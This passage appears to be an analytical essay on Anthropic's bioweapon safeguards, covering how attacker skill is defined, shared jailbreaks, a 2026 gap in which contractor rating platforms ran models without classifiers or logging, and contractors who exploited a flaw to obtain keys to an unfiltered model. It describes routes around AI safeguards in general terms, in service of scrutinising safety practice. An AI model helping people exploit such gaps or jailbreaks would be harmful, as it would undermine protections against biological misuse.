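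Another problem is that both thresholds define the attacker by technical background, but whether the filters work depends on the attacker's skill at getting around them, which is a different thing. A computer security specialist with a STEM degree fits Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, and may know almost nothing about biology but a great deal about tricking software. The phrase "basic technical backgrounds" could make this person seem easy to stop, when they might be among the hardest.

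Anthropic said its 2024 tests of model capabilities would consider the extra performance a realistic attacker could get from expert prompting, further training of the model and supporting software. Safeguards need to withstand an attacker with the same skills.

A novice can also copy a jailbreak that someone else has posted online or sold. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the best jailbreaker who is willing to share, whatever that person knows about biology. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible. If he is right, skilled outsiders may know of weaknesses that Anthropic has not found.

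### The contractor screening gap

In 2026, Anthropic found that some people could use its models without the filters. Its August risk report covers the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers to help train them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic introduced classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on these platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

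Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and many "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 actors have less money and scientific skill than more advanced threat actors, but that may not make them easier to screen out. A hiring check has to detect bad intentions, and a person with a basic technical background may be no easier to catch than a virologist. A STEM degree might help them get the job. In a footnote, Anthropic says that a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of the vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

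At the invented rate of one would-be attacker per million people, a random group of 50,000 would include one only about once every 20 years. But contractors aren't a random group. A would-be attacker who learned that the job came with an unfiltered model would have a reason to apply.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off the logging of flagged conversations along with the blocking. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic had said that if trusted users got a model with weaker safeguards, other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, should provide equal assurance. On the contractor platforms, much of the vetting was inadequate and no one reviewed flagged conversations. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report. Anthropic originally rated the risk in February as very low but now rates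 it as low.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

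Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning is convincing for novices, who would probably need weeks of guidance, but weaker for a trained person with one specific question. The review of what people asked is therefore better evidence than the length of the conversations, though it depended on Claude Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous questions that people might have disguised.

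A separate incident on the same platforms involved people with technical skill but no known interest in biology. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. thezvi thinks the contractors are unlikely to have used the access for biological weapons and more likely to have used the model's answers to train another model. Given what happened on the contractor platforms, if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route without classifiers.
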